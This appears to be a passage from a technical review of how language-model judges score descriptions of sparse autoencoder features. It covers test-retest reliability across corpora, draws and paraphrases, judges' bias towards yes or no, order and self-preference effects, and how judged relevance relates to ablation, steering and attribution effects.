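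A judge given "factor the quadratic" and the description "mathematics" should answer yes, but that answer will be scored as wrong. The description may still be the best summary of the passages that activate the feature. An accurate description would be something like "mathematics except algebra", with a further exception for every other topic that has its own feature. An explainer given only activating passages is unlikely to identify the topics missing from them.

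Absorption could also distort the tests with close negatives. In this example, the decoder directions m and m + a have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so a search for similar features would probably pair them. Algebra passages would then become close negatives for the mathematics feature, and the judge would be marked wrong for recognising algebra as mathematics. Some of the drop in AUC in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* may come from such cases, though the experiment doesn't separate them from cases where the description is too broad.

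When the judge says yes at a token where the feature is inactive, a researcher can work out the likely reason in stages. If careful readers think the description doesn't fit the token, the judge misread the text. If they think it does fit, the researcher can have a model that hasn't seen the description write passages like the activating ones. If the feature fires on nearly all of those passages, its description is probably too broad. If it is often inactive on them, the feature itself has gaps, and the list of features active at the original token may show why. For example, if an algebra feature is active where the mathematics feature should be, that is a sign of absorption. In that case, it may be fairer to count the judge's yes as correct whenever either feature fires.

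## Repeated scoring under changed settings

A judge is reliable if it gives the same answer when it scores the same case again, and valid if that answer is right. A judge that marks every token as relevant is perfectly reliable but nearly always wrong. Reliability still matters, because if the answer changes when nothing important has changed, at least one of the answers must be wrong.

Repeated scoring cannot reveal a fault that is present in every run. For example, Chen points out that if marks in the test items give away the answer under every setting, changing the settings won't expose the problem.

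### Four changes with the same judge

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores move when researchers change parts of the procedure. Their four main experiments used one autoencoder for Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features, and one for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with 65,536. A separate comparison added two other types of autoencoder for each model. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and scored them by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, always with Gemini Flash as the judge. Each of the four main experiments changed one thing:

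- **Corpus:** the Pile (a mixed collection dominated by web text), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
- **Draw:** five random sets of ten passages, taken from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original description or one of three rewordings, all scored on the same passages.

The two experiments that used a new corpus or a new draw gave the judge a new description of the feature along with new test material.

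The main measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The between-feature variance measures how much features differ from one another, and the within-feature variance measures how much one feature's score changes across settings. If the standard deviations are 0.10 between features and 0.05 within them, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8. If the between-feature standard deviation were only 0.05, the ICC would fall to 0.5, even though each feature's score would be just as steady. A low ICC can therefore mean that scores change a lot between settings or that the features are too alike to tell apart. By the usual convention, values under 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good.

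Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028, 0.155 | 0.151, 0.414 | 0.076, 0.018 | 0.122, 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021, −0.049 | 0.178, 0.071 | 0.349, 0.162 | −0.010, −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568, 0.435 | 0.747, 0.846 | 0.295, 0.129 | 0.480, 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860, 0.930 | 0.824, 0.926 | 0.240, 0.267 | 0.650, 0.849 |

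Although a ratio of variances cannot be negative, its estimate can be when scores for the same feature differ from each other more than chance would predict from the differences between features.

Detection was the most stable score overall, but fuzzing was more stable under new draws, and simulation was slightly more stable under paraphrase. The most worrying finding for token-level judging is fuzzing's result under paraphrase, 0.240 and 0.267. Of the four methods, fuzzing comes closest to judging individual tokens, and its scores should change little when a description is reworded without changing its meaning.

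Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing responds to surface wording rather than meaning. However, the average fuzzing scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, and a judge that is close to guessing may change its answers for almost any reason. The paper describes a version of fuzzing that marks right and wrong tokens within activating passages, much like the early EleutherAI test on which Llama 3 70B did so badly. The result is good evidence against using this test with this judge, but weaker evidence about a judge that can do the task.

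They also estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in scores. In their full table, the type of autoencoder accounts for 0 to 3% of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of score and model, and 15% for detection on Apertus. The main text gives somewhat different percentages but supports the same conclusion. Corpus and draw account for most of the rest, except for fuzzing on Apertus, where paraphrase alone accounts for 57%. These shares depend on which alternatives the researchers chose. Replacing web text with program code is a drastic change, while the three types of autoencoder may be fairly similar.

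### Steady averages and changing rankings

Across the four versions of each description, the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.660 and 0.671, and the average fuzzing score between 0.563 and 0.567. Individual features' scores could still have varied much more than this, because averaging over 250 features shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 16. If every feature's score moved by 0.1 at random, the average would typically move by less than 0.01, while the order of the features could change completely.

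Van der Ben and colleagues measured changes in the order by comparing the ten best features under each setting. If two such lists share m features, their Jaccard overlap is m / (20 − m). The *lift* is this overlap divided by the overlap expected from random lists. On Pythia, the reported lifts under paraphrase correspond to nine shared features out of ten for detection, seven for simulation and three for fuzzing.

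New draws changed the rankings more. When features were ranked by simulation score, the top-ten lists from two different draws shared about a third of a feature on average, no more than random lists would. Feature 2208 in Pythia shows that simulation scores can vary widely even when the description hardly changes. In all five draws, the explainer described it as algebraic equations and variable assignments, or something very close. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, while its detection score was 0.650 every time. For this feature, the instability in simulation score must come mainly from the test passages or the judge's answers.

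Some averages also shifted between draws. Average simulation scores over the five draws ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus. Ranking the draws by average simulation score gave the same order on both models, and so did ranking them by average purity. This is odd because chance differences between samples should mostly cancel over so many features, and they shouldn't match between two unrelated models. Something seems to have affected whole draws at once, perhaps a shared random seed that arranged the passages in the same way each time. A shift in all the scores lowers the ICC for draws, so the ICC may exaggerate how much features moved relative to one another. Such a shift doesn't affect the overlap between top-ten lists, which was just as poor.

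Simulation here also differed from simulation in the neuron work. The printed prompt calls for one number per text, although the paper describes the score as comparing activations at each token. The score's instability may not carry over to token-by-token simulation.

Part of the trouble is that the tests were small. Detection used at most ten active and ten inactive passages, so with a full set, one changed verdict moves a balanced score by 0.05. In the draw experiment, the standard deviation of detection scores across features was only about 0.05 to 0.06, so one or two changed verdicts could move a feature far up or down the ranking. With the 100 active and 100 inactive passages that Paulo and colleagues used, one changed verdict moves the score by 0.005.

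Averaging several draws would also help. If draws behave like independent raters, the reliability formula given earlier for averaged human ratings applies. Reaching an ICC of 0.75 for detection would then take about 14 draws on Pythia, where the ICC is 0.178, and about 40 on Apertus. Where the ICC is zero or negative, averaging would not help under this formula.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a less demanding precaution called a Stability Check. The researcher repeats the scoring with several random draws and distrusts the scores if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top lists have less than twice the overlap expected by chance. In their own experiments, all four scores fall below the ICC threshold on both models.

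### When a different score is not a mistake

Low agreement between corpora is harder to interpret than low agreement between draws, because a feature may do different things in different kinds of text. A test that detected this difference would be working properly.

Feature 7223 in Pythia is a mild case of a description changing with the dataset. Its description was about species of bacteria and infection on the Pile, and about computer viruses on GitHub code. The descriptions had simulation scores of 0.87 and 0.79, so both predicted the activations well, and the feature probably covers a broader idea of infection. A judge given the biological description would label the feature irrelevant to a passage about antivirus software, where it may well be active.

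The descriptions of feature 4081 in Apertus have nothing obvious in common: titles and headings on the Pile, passive constructions with "by" on Wikipedia, and assembly language on GitHub. Either the feature has several unrelated uses or some of the descriptions are poor. In both cases, the verdict on a token depends heavily on which corpus the explainer was given.

Specialisation can't explain all of the disagreement between corpora. The Pile and C4 both consist largely of general web text, yet the features with the best simulation scores on one were no more likely than chance to have the best scores on the other. Van der Ben and colleagues take this as a sign of noise in how passages were sampled. That seems right to me only for the part of the disagreement that also appears between samples drawn from the same corpus.

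The corpus also determines which features a researcher can test. Of the Pythia features in the experiment, 258 were active somewhere in the Pile sample and 215 in the Wikipedia sample, but only 190 were active in all four samples. For questions about particular tokens, it makes sense to write and test a feature's description on the kind of text those tokens come from.

### Changing the judge

Gemini Flash was the judge throughout, so these results don't show what happens when a different model judges. Three other studies give some evidence, but only as scores for whole features or averages over many features.

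In the oldest comparison, which used models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same median fuzzing score to the same descriptions, while Llama 8B gave a lower one. For detection, Paulo and colleagues report medians of 0.72 for Claude, 0.74 for Llama 70B and 0.70 for Llama 8B. The middle half of Claude's detection scores ran from 0.58 to 0.87, a wider range than Llama 70B's 0.63 to 0.85, so the two judges can't have scored every feature alike. The medians don't show how often they disagreed on a passage.

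Chen found a larger gap in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, where Gemini 2.0 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.812. This was not a controlled comparison of the two models, but a gap of 0.05 is larger than many published differences between autoencoders.

The evidence on newer judges comes from Jin and colleagues, who had GPT-5 redo judgments that GPT-5-mini had made. They sampled 128 features for each of five kinds of autoencoder, with 15 test passages per feature.

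| Autoencoder | Average score, GPT-5-mini | Average score, GPT-5 | Correlation across features |
|---|---|---|---|
| C²R | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.94 |
| Batch TopK | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.89 |
| OrtSAE | 0.920 | 0.915 | 0.81 |
| Matryoshka | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.89 |
| TopK | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.94 |

Both judges rank the five autoencoders in the same order, and their averages differ by less than 0.01, so the choice between these two judges hardly matters for comparing autoencoders. It matters more for individual features, since a correlation of 0.81 means that one judge's scores account for only about two thirds of the variance in the other's.

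The two models come from the same company and probably behave alike in many ways, so switching to a model from another family would be a harder test. The correlations are also high partly because both judges are scored against the same answer key, and a description that is wrong about when the feature fires will lower both scores. The figures support using the smaller model as a reasonable substitute for the larger one on whole passages, but they don't measure how often the two would agree about one marked token.

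### Leaning towards yes

Some judges accept too many invalid outputs. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested how well language models check feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The models correctly identified more than 96% of the valid outputs but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

A judge with those two rates would label 75% of inactive tokens as relevant, so nearly all of its "relevant" labels for a rare feature would be wrong.

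As in the comparisons with human raters, high agreement can hide this problem. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), models checked a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be more acceptable than the other. A panel of models flagged only 1.7% of the pairs, although 5.5% were faulty by the study's human standard. Six of the seven models were worse at finding faults in this benchmark than a single human judge, and the seventh only did as well.

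The lean can also be towards no. People tend to endorse whatever a question asserts, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Braun tested language models for the same tendency, using classification questions about legal texts. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Braun's 37,975 question variations showed a lean towards no in English. The 2026 benchmark itself found that some models lean strongly towards yes and others towards no.

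These experiments concerned programs, grammar, law and logic. There is less direct evidence from features, but most of it suggests that judges are biased towards answering yes. Llama 3 70B accepted too many wrongly marked passages in EleutherAI's first fuzzing test, and Qwen accepted about twice as many personality features as the psychologists did. Since the direction of the bias varies between models, anyone using a new judge should measure its bias on tokens with known answers.

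The probability benchmark reports the lower of two accuracies, one on tokens where the answer is yes and one on tokens where it is no. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 0 on this measure, whatever the mix of items, while its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. The judge with rates of 96% and 25% would score 0.25, compared with a balanced accuracy of about 0.6.

A panel of judges helps only if it combines the votes sensibly. Imagine three judges with those rates that make their mistakes independently.

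| Rule for the panel | Active tokens accepted | Inactive tokens rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 96% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 99.5% | 16% |
| A single no is enough to reject | 88% | 58% |

A majority vote makes the bias toward yes worse, because each judge wrongly says yes for most inactive tokens. *Beyond Consensus* also found that letting a minority veto a yes worked better than majority voting, though the individual models' poor judgment still limited the results. Real judges share many of their mistakes, so the gain from a veto would be smaller than in the table.

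The more effective remedy in *Beyond Consensus* was to estimate the judges' bias from a small set of human labels and correct for it. This reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid outputs to 1.2%, half that of the best panel. Their method is a regression, but a simple version shows the idea. If a judge has recall r and specificity s and says yes to a share y of the tokens, the true share is

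π = (y − (1 − s)) / (r + s − 1).

With r = 0.96, s = 0.25 and y = 0.82, the true share π is 0.07 / 0.21, or one third. Because the divisor is small, an error of one percentage point in y changes π by nearly five points. The correction estimates how often a description fits overall, but it can't identify which of the yes answers were wrong.

If the judge provides probabilities, moving the cutoff for a yes may remove much of its bias toward one answer. According to the probability benchmark, earlier work often removed such biases by calibration. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for judgments about features.

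### The order of the items

In detection and fuzzing, the judge sees several passages at once. Paulo and colleagues shuffle five passages per prompt, *SAEBench* shuffles 14, and Jin and colleagues present 15 in random order. None of these experiments reports whether a passage gets a different verdict when it comes first rather than last.

When Villuri and colleagues forced undecided judges to choose between two responses, the judges usually took whichever came first. Order might also affect judgments about features, but this is only an inference, since answering yes or no about each passage is a different task from choosing between two responses.

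Shuffling still leaves any effect of position in the scores as noise, and the order may not vary between runs. Chen could reproduce the order of the items in every stored Neuronpedia run because the software shuffles them with a fixed seed. A repeated run with the same seed uses the same order, so it will look more reliable than it should.

Putting one passage in each prompt prevents other passages from affecting the verdict, but it means repeating the instructions every time. It takes less compute to run a few hundred items in batches, in two different orders, and count the verdicts that change. If few change, the larger batches are probably safe to use.

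### The wording of the question

Researchers have directly tested the effect of rewording the description on features, with the results given above, but not the effect of rewording the question. The same judge could give different answers to "Is this feature relevant to the marked token?" and "Is the marked token an instance of the description?"

Existing prompts encourage opposite answers. Jin and colleagues advise the judge not to be "overly specific" in interpreting the description, which probably encourages yes. In their purity test, van der Ben and colleagues instruct the judge to choose the lower rating when uncertain, which encourages no. Neither study measured the effect of its instruction, and two judges given these different instructions could disagree for that reason alone.

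Asking each question in a positive and a negative form would expose a judge that prefers one answer. "Does the description suit this token?" and "Is the description unsuitable for this token?" should get opposite answers. "Doesn't the description suit this token?" would not work as the negative form because, as Braun points out, a yes to such a question can mean either agreement or disagreement. Requiring the two answers to be consistent doubles the number of questions and leaves some tokens without a verdict, but a single answer for those tokens would have been hard to trust.

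### Text from the judge's own family

A model might also favour text that it or a closely related model wrote. This matters for features because researchers often use the same model as explainer and judge.

The usual scoring methods, detection and fuzzing, give some protection against a judge's bias toward its own descriptions, because the judge doesn't rate the description itself. If the bias made it answer yes more often, its accuracy would rise on active passages and fall on inactive ones. An explainer related to the judge could still gain an advantage if both interpret a vague phrase the same way. The risk of bias is greater when the judge rates how well a description fits and there is no answer key.

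Two comparisons allow a rough check. With Gemini Flash as the judge, van der Ben and colleagues report these averages for descriptions by Gemini Flash and by GPT-4o mini:

| Model studied | Detection, Gemini's descriptions | Detection, GPT's descriptions | Fuzzing, Gemini's descriptions | Fuzzing, GPT's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.643 | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.550 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.617 | 0.623 | 0.520 | 0.525 |

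Gemini's own descriptions did very slightly better on one model and very slightly worse on the other. Paulo and colleagues got similar results with older models. Median fuzzing scores were 0.76 for Llama 70B's descriptions, 0.75 for Claude's and 0.75 for human-written ones. In simulation, the human descriptions did best, scoring 0.36 compared with 0.29 for Llama's.

The comparisons show no sign of a large preference, but neither can rule out a small one. If GPT-4o mini wrote better descriptions and Gemini favoured its own, the two effects could cancel. Separating them requires two models that each write descriptions and then score both sets. For example, model A might give its own descriptions 0.76 and B's 0.74, while model B gives A's 0.75 and its own 0.77. The two sets would then be equally good on average, with each model scoring its own 0.02 higher than the other's.

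Gemini Flash judged paraphrases it had written itself, which van der Ben and colleagues warned could make the scores look too stable. When GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the ICC on Pythia fell from 0.860 to 0.797 for simulation and from 0.650 to 0.459 for purity, but rose from 0.824 to 0.868 for detection and from 0.240 to 0.328 for fuzzing. Only the drop for purity is large, and fuzzing is unreliable with either model's paraphrases.

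## Interventions on the feature

To find out whether a feature affects what the model writes, researchers have to change the feature and measure the output. A judge's relevance ratings can't establish this, even if they match human ratings, pass the controls and stay the same when repeated. Results so far suggest that a "relevant" rating only weakly predicts a feature's effect, though few experiments have tested this directly.

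### Measuring an effect at one token

The experimenter chooses an output Y, such as the log-probability of a particular next word. Let x be the model's vector at the token, f the feature's activation there, and d the feature's column of the decoder matrix. The feature adds f·d to the reconstruction of x.

*Ablation* removes the feature and runs the rest of the model again:

effect of ablation = Y(x − f·d) − Y(x)

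The experimenter subtracts f·d from x, not from the reconstruction x̂. Replacing x with x̂ would also remove everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and that alone could change the output.

*Steering* adds an amount c of the feature, which can be negative:

effect of steering = Y(x + c·d) − Y(x)

*Attribution* estimates the feature's contribution without removing it. The gradient g is the rate at which Y rises as the feature's activation rises. If that rate stayed the same all the way down to zero activation, the contribution would be

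attribution = f · g

Ablation requires a separate run of the model for each feature at each token. A single backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training, gives g for every feature and token at once. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses a more general version of this gradient method, which multiplies the gradient by the difference in activation between two prompts and sums the results over tokens.

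The table extends the earlier invented example, "After the meeting she took a short walk by the river". Y is the natural logarithm of the probability of "walk" after "short". Without any intervention, that probability is 12%.

| Description | f | g | f · g | Estimated probability after removal | Actual probability after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brief time or small distance | 8.1 | 0.06 | 0.486 | 7.4% | 7% |
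| Short selling | 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 12% | 12% |
| Words beginning with S | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | 12% | 12% |

For the brief-time feature, the estimate multiplies the 12% probability of "walk" by e^−0.486, or 0.615. The letter-S feature contributes nothing because it is inactive, but adding 10 units of it would multiply the probability by about e^−0.3 and reduce it to 8.9%, perhaps in favour of "stroll". A feature can therefore make one word less likely and another more likely, and the label "relevant" doesn't specify which word is affected or in which direction.

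Attribution is usually a good estimate of an intervention's effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested it on four language models in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* When an ablation changed the output at all, attribution predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases. It also matched the effect of small steering steps almost exactly. But at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the estimate was badly off for most features because the gradient had changed along the way. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found that attribution sometimes underestimates true effects, and that integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points along the path, improve the estimate significantly.

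### Why activations don't settle the question

Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues ranked features for this kind of task by how closely their activations were associated with the model's success. Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter of the size, so this feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The gradient predicted both results. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing the data, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

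For example, suppose two features always have the same activation in ordinary text, but the model uses only the second to choose its next word. Both track the output perfectly, but removing the first has no effect. More generally, Guo and colleagues prove that if an edit moves the model's activity in a direction in which it never varies on ordinary text, then activations and outputs on ordinary text can't determine the size or sign of the effect without further assumptions about the model. A judge has even less information than those activations and outputs provide.

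A claim about a feature's effect also has to name two positions, the token where the feature is active and the token where the output changes. For example, a feature that fires on "Turkey" can influence the word predicted after "speak". On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the features that Guo and colleagues selected had a noticeable attribution, although their activation at the last token of the prompt predicted almost no effect. Nearly all of these features were inactive at the last token and acted from earlier ones.

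### Early results from neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, sampled from those with simulation scores of at least 0.8. Even these descriptions had a precision of only 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 when used to predict when the neurons fire.

One study tested whether neurons affect a model's output by using prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". As the model processed this prompt, the researchers replaced the values of some neurons with the values they had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carried the year, the model should have answered 2001. Neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions and scores did no better than random neurons on most tasks, with the exception of numbers.

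Neurons chosen by their activations on the task's own words did far better. In the first layer, the top fifth of them accounted for 80% of the effect. So in this experiment activations helped predict a neuron's effect, and much of that information was missing from the descriptions. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because neurons tend to mix several meanings and the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

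### Scoring a description by what the feature does

Paulo and colleagues designed *intervention scoring* for sparse autoencoder features. They define an output feature as one that causes a property of the model's output that is easy to explain in words. The score measures how much more plausible a description z becomes after a scorer reads text that the model wrote under the intervention:

S = E[log p(z | text with the intervention)] − E[log p(z | text without it)]

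If the description "numbers" has a probability of 0.02 after the altered text and 0.005 after the normal text, the score for that pair is log 4, or about 1.39.

A very strong intervention can make the model repeat one word forever, which is easy to describe but not informative. They therefore compared features at the same intervention strength:

σ = E[D_KL(p(·|x) ‖ p_I(·|x))]

Here p and p_I are the model's next-token probabilities without and with the intervention, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how much they differ. For each feature, a search adjusted the amount added until σ was within about 10% of the target.

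Each of the 30 test prompts ended at the first token where the feature fired. The model then wrote up to eight tokens with the feature turned up. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the descriptions from the tokens whose probabilities rose most on ten other prompts, and it also did the scoring. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, real features scored higher than features of a random autoencoder, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones.

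Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features whose activating text was harder to describe were, on average, slightly easier to describe by their effects. One example is the reputation feature mentioned earlier, which fires where a word about reputation is likely to come next. Very different passages can lead up to such a word. To describe them, an explainer would have to work out much of what the model computed to predict the word, but the words the feature promotes follow a simple pattern.

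The correlation doesn't show that a "relevant" verdict predicts a weaker effect, because fuzzing tested descriptions of the input, while intervention scoring tested different descriptions written from the output. Fixing σ also removed most of the differences in how strongly the features affected the model.

### Whether input descriptions predict outputs

The output test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, described earlier, compares descriptions of the passages that activate a feature with descriptions of the tokens it promotes, using the same outputs for both. For features in Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge picked the correct set of texts out of three 49.2% of the time with the first kind of description and 56.5% with the second. Random guessing would give 33.3%. If the judge guessed at random whenever it did not recognise the match, it recognised about 24% of the features from the first kind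 of description and 35% from the second.

Input descriptions therefore carry some information about a feature's effect. The researchers also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features by hand. The two were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, they described complementary aspects of the feature, or the output description was a more general version of the input one. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement is probably lower among features in general.

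A feature can be relevant to a token without steering the model toward that token's meaning. Arad and colleagues describe a feature that fires strongly on tokens like "primary", so a judge would rightly call it relevant there. Steering with it at high strength makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school", rather than write about primary things.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* works from the model's weights instead of example passages. It uses the rule mentioned earlier to check whether the tokens a feature promotes form a coherent group. Cohen's kappa between this rule and the Llama 3 70B judge averaged 0.83. The judge's agreement shows only that the tokens belong together, so the study also removed features from the running model. It compared each coherent feature with one that had failed the rule but fired at the same position and had a decoder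 vector of similar length.

Removing the coherent feature changed the score of its top token more than removing the other feature did in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for coherent features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. This is the best evidence that a judgment about meaning can correspond to a measurable effect, although the judgment was about the tokens a feature promotes, not a token in a passage. Part of the result follows from the method, because subtracting a vector that points towards a token tends to lower that token's score.

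The same study found features that work mainly by directing attention, which determines the earlier tokens the model draws on. Removing one of these features changed the relevant attention weights far more than removing a comparison feature did, with median ratios of 43 or more for features that affect a token's attention query. Such a feature need not correspond to any recognisable word, so a judge looking for a shared meaning could easily call it irrelevant at a token where it has a large effect.

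### Interpretability scores and steering success

The largest comparison covers whole autoencoders. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 of them on three language models. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's detection test. For steering, they turned up a feature and had a judge rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the described concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and was fluent (F):

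steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a feature gets no credit for forcing its concept into unreadable text.

Kendall's τ measures how well the ranking of autoencoders by interpretability agrees with their ranking by usefulness for steering. Without ties, it is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Over all 90 autoencoders, τ was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs.

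Wang and colleagues then kept only features that greatly changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved substantially, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B. But τ fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. Interpretability scores were therefore little help in choosing an autoencoder once the researchers had selected each autoencoder's most effective features.

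These averages over many features could hide a stronger or weaker link within each autoencoder. Steering also doesn't measure what a feature contributed to a particular word. The original steering scores were so close to zero that noise may have hidden some of the relationship.

### When one intervention gives the wrong answer

The model may be using a feature even if ablating it has no effect. Suppose two features are active and the model needs only one of them to get an answer right. Ablation then makes the answer wrong only if it removes both. The model may also recover the same information from another token (*Many Are My Names*, 2026).

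In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that suppressing any one of three features in Qwen3 1.7B left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but suppressing all three at the same setting filled the instructions with placeholder text. A strict test detected placeholders in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the model equally far in random directions.

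The effect also depends on the strength of the intervention. Another Qwen feature was described as relating to the model's disclaimers that it is an AI. At baseline, 87.5% of replies to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. Turning the feature up eventually reduced this to zero. At a middle setting, the model often replied in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those replies were fully coherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen saw a cleaner switch of the same kind in Gemma 2 2B. They screened 50 Qwen features and found no further coherent cases, partly because the text degraded before the intervention was strong enough to change its style.

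*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) points out that successfully steering a behaviour with a feature doesn't establish that the feature normally carries out the computation behind that behaviour.

Testing many features also produces some apparent effects by luck. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, presented at a 2026 workshop, uses repeated pairs of runs with and without each feature. The evidence that a feature is necessary accumulates in an e-value, whose expected size is at most 1 if the feature isn't necessary. Researchers can therefore stop collecting data whenever they like without raising the risk of a false positive. To accept k of K candidates while limiting the expected share of false discoveries to α, the usual rule requires each accepted e-value to be at least

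K / (α · k)

Khera applied this to GPT-2 small on sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Of 89 candidate features, 6 passed at α = 0.05, which under this rule means each had an e-value of at least 297. Five of the six already had published descriptions that matched the task. This is encouraging, but testing whether fit predicts effect also requires knowing how many of the other 83 had matching descriptions.

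### What a text-based verdict adds

If an ablation lowers the probability of "walk" by five percentage points, that number alone isn't enough to tell whether the feature represents short distances, leisure or something about grammar. Intervention scoring, the output test and the steering score all use a language model to interpret the change.

A relevant feature can be useful even if it has no effect on the next word. Someone who wants to find every passage about share prices needs to know what the model represents, whether or not the model uses that information immediately. Wang and colleagues likewise expect descriptions to still be useful for filtering and creating data, despite their results on steering.

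Judging text takes little compute compared with ablation, and it doesn't require access to the model once someone has published the descriptions. It saves much less compute compared with attribution. For a researcher with the weights, one backward pass estimates how much every feature at every earlier token contributed to one output, while a judge needs a separate decision for each feature and token. A sensible approach is to use attribution to find features that probably mattered, ablate the most important ones, and have a judge decide whether their descriptions explain the result.

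### Before "relevant" can mean "contributed to the output"

More context alone won't let a judge determine whether a feature contributed. The prompt would need to include evidence from the model, starting with the output in question. Golimblevskaia and colleagues show one way to supply it for transcoders. They estimate a feature's contribution to the score of an output token y as

f · (d · J · u_y)

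where u_y is the vector that the model uses to score y, and J describes how a change at the feature's layer carries through to the end of the model. They then mark the output tokens that the feature influenced before passing the text to an explainer. A judge could receive the same marks and decide whether the influence matches the description.

If the prompt reveals that the feature had an effect, the judge's "yes" is not independent evidence of that effect. It is cleaner to ask the judge whether the feature fits the token without showing it the measurement, and to record the effect separately. The record should include the output measured, the direction and size of the change, and the effect of removing a comparison feature of similar strength at the same token. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) measures effects separately in each context, which also makes sense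 here because a feature's average effect may differ from its effect at the token in question.

| Does the description fit? | Does removal change the output? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The feature contributed, and its description may explain how |
| Yes | No | The model didn't need the feature for this output, or another feature compensated |
| No | Yes | The feature contributed, but its description misses what it does here |
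| No | No | There is no sign of relevance beyond the activation itself |

In the second row, removing a group of related features can help distinguish between the two explanations. In the third row, a description of the promoted tokens may work better.

No published experiment appears to have compared a judge's yes-or-no verdicts on single tokens with the effects of ablating the feature at those tokens. One could collect verdicts on a few thousand cases where a feature is active and check whether ablating it has a larger effect when the verdict is yes than when it is no. The cases would have to be matched by activation strength, because strong activations tend to fit the feature's description better and also to have larger effects, since attribution is activation times gradient. If the difference disappeared after matching, activation strength alone would predict the effect as well as the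 judge does.
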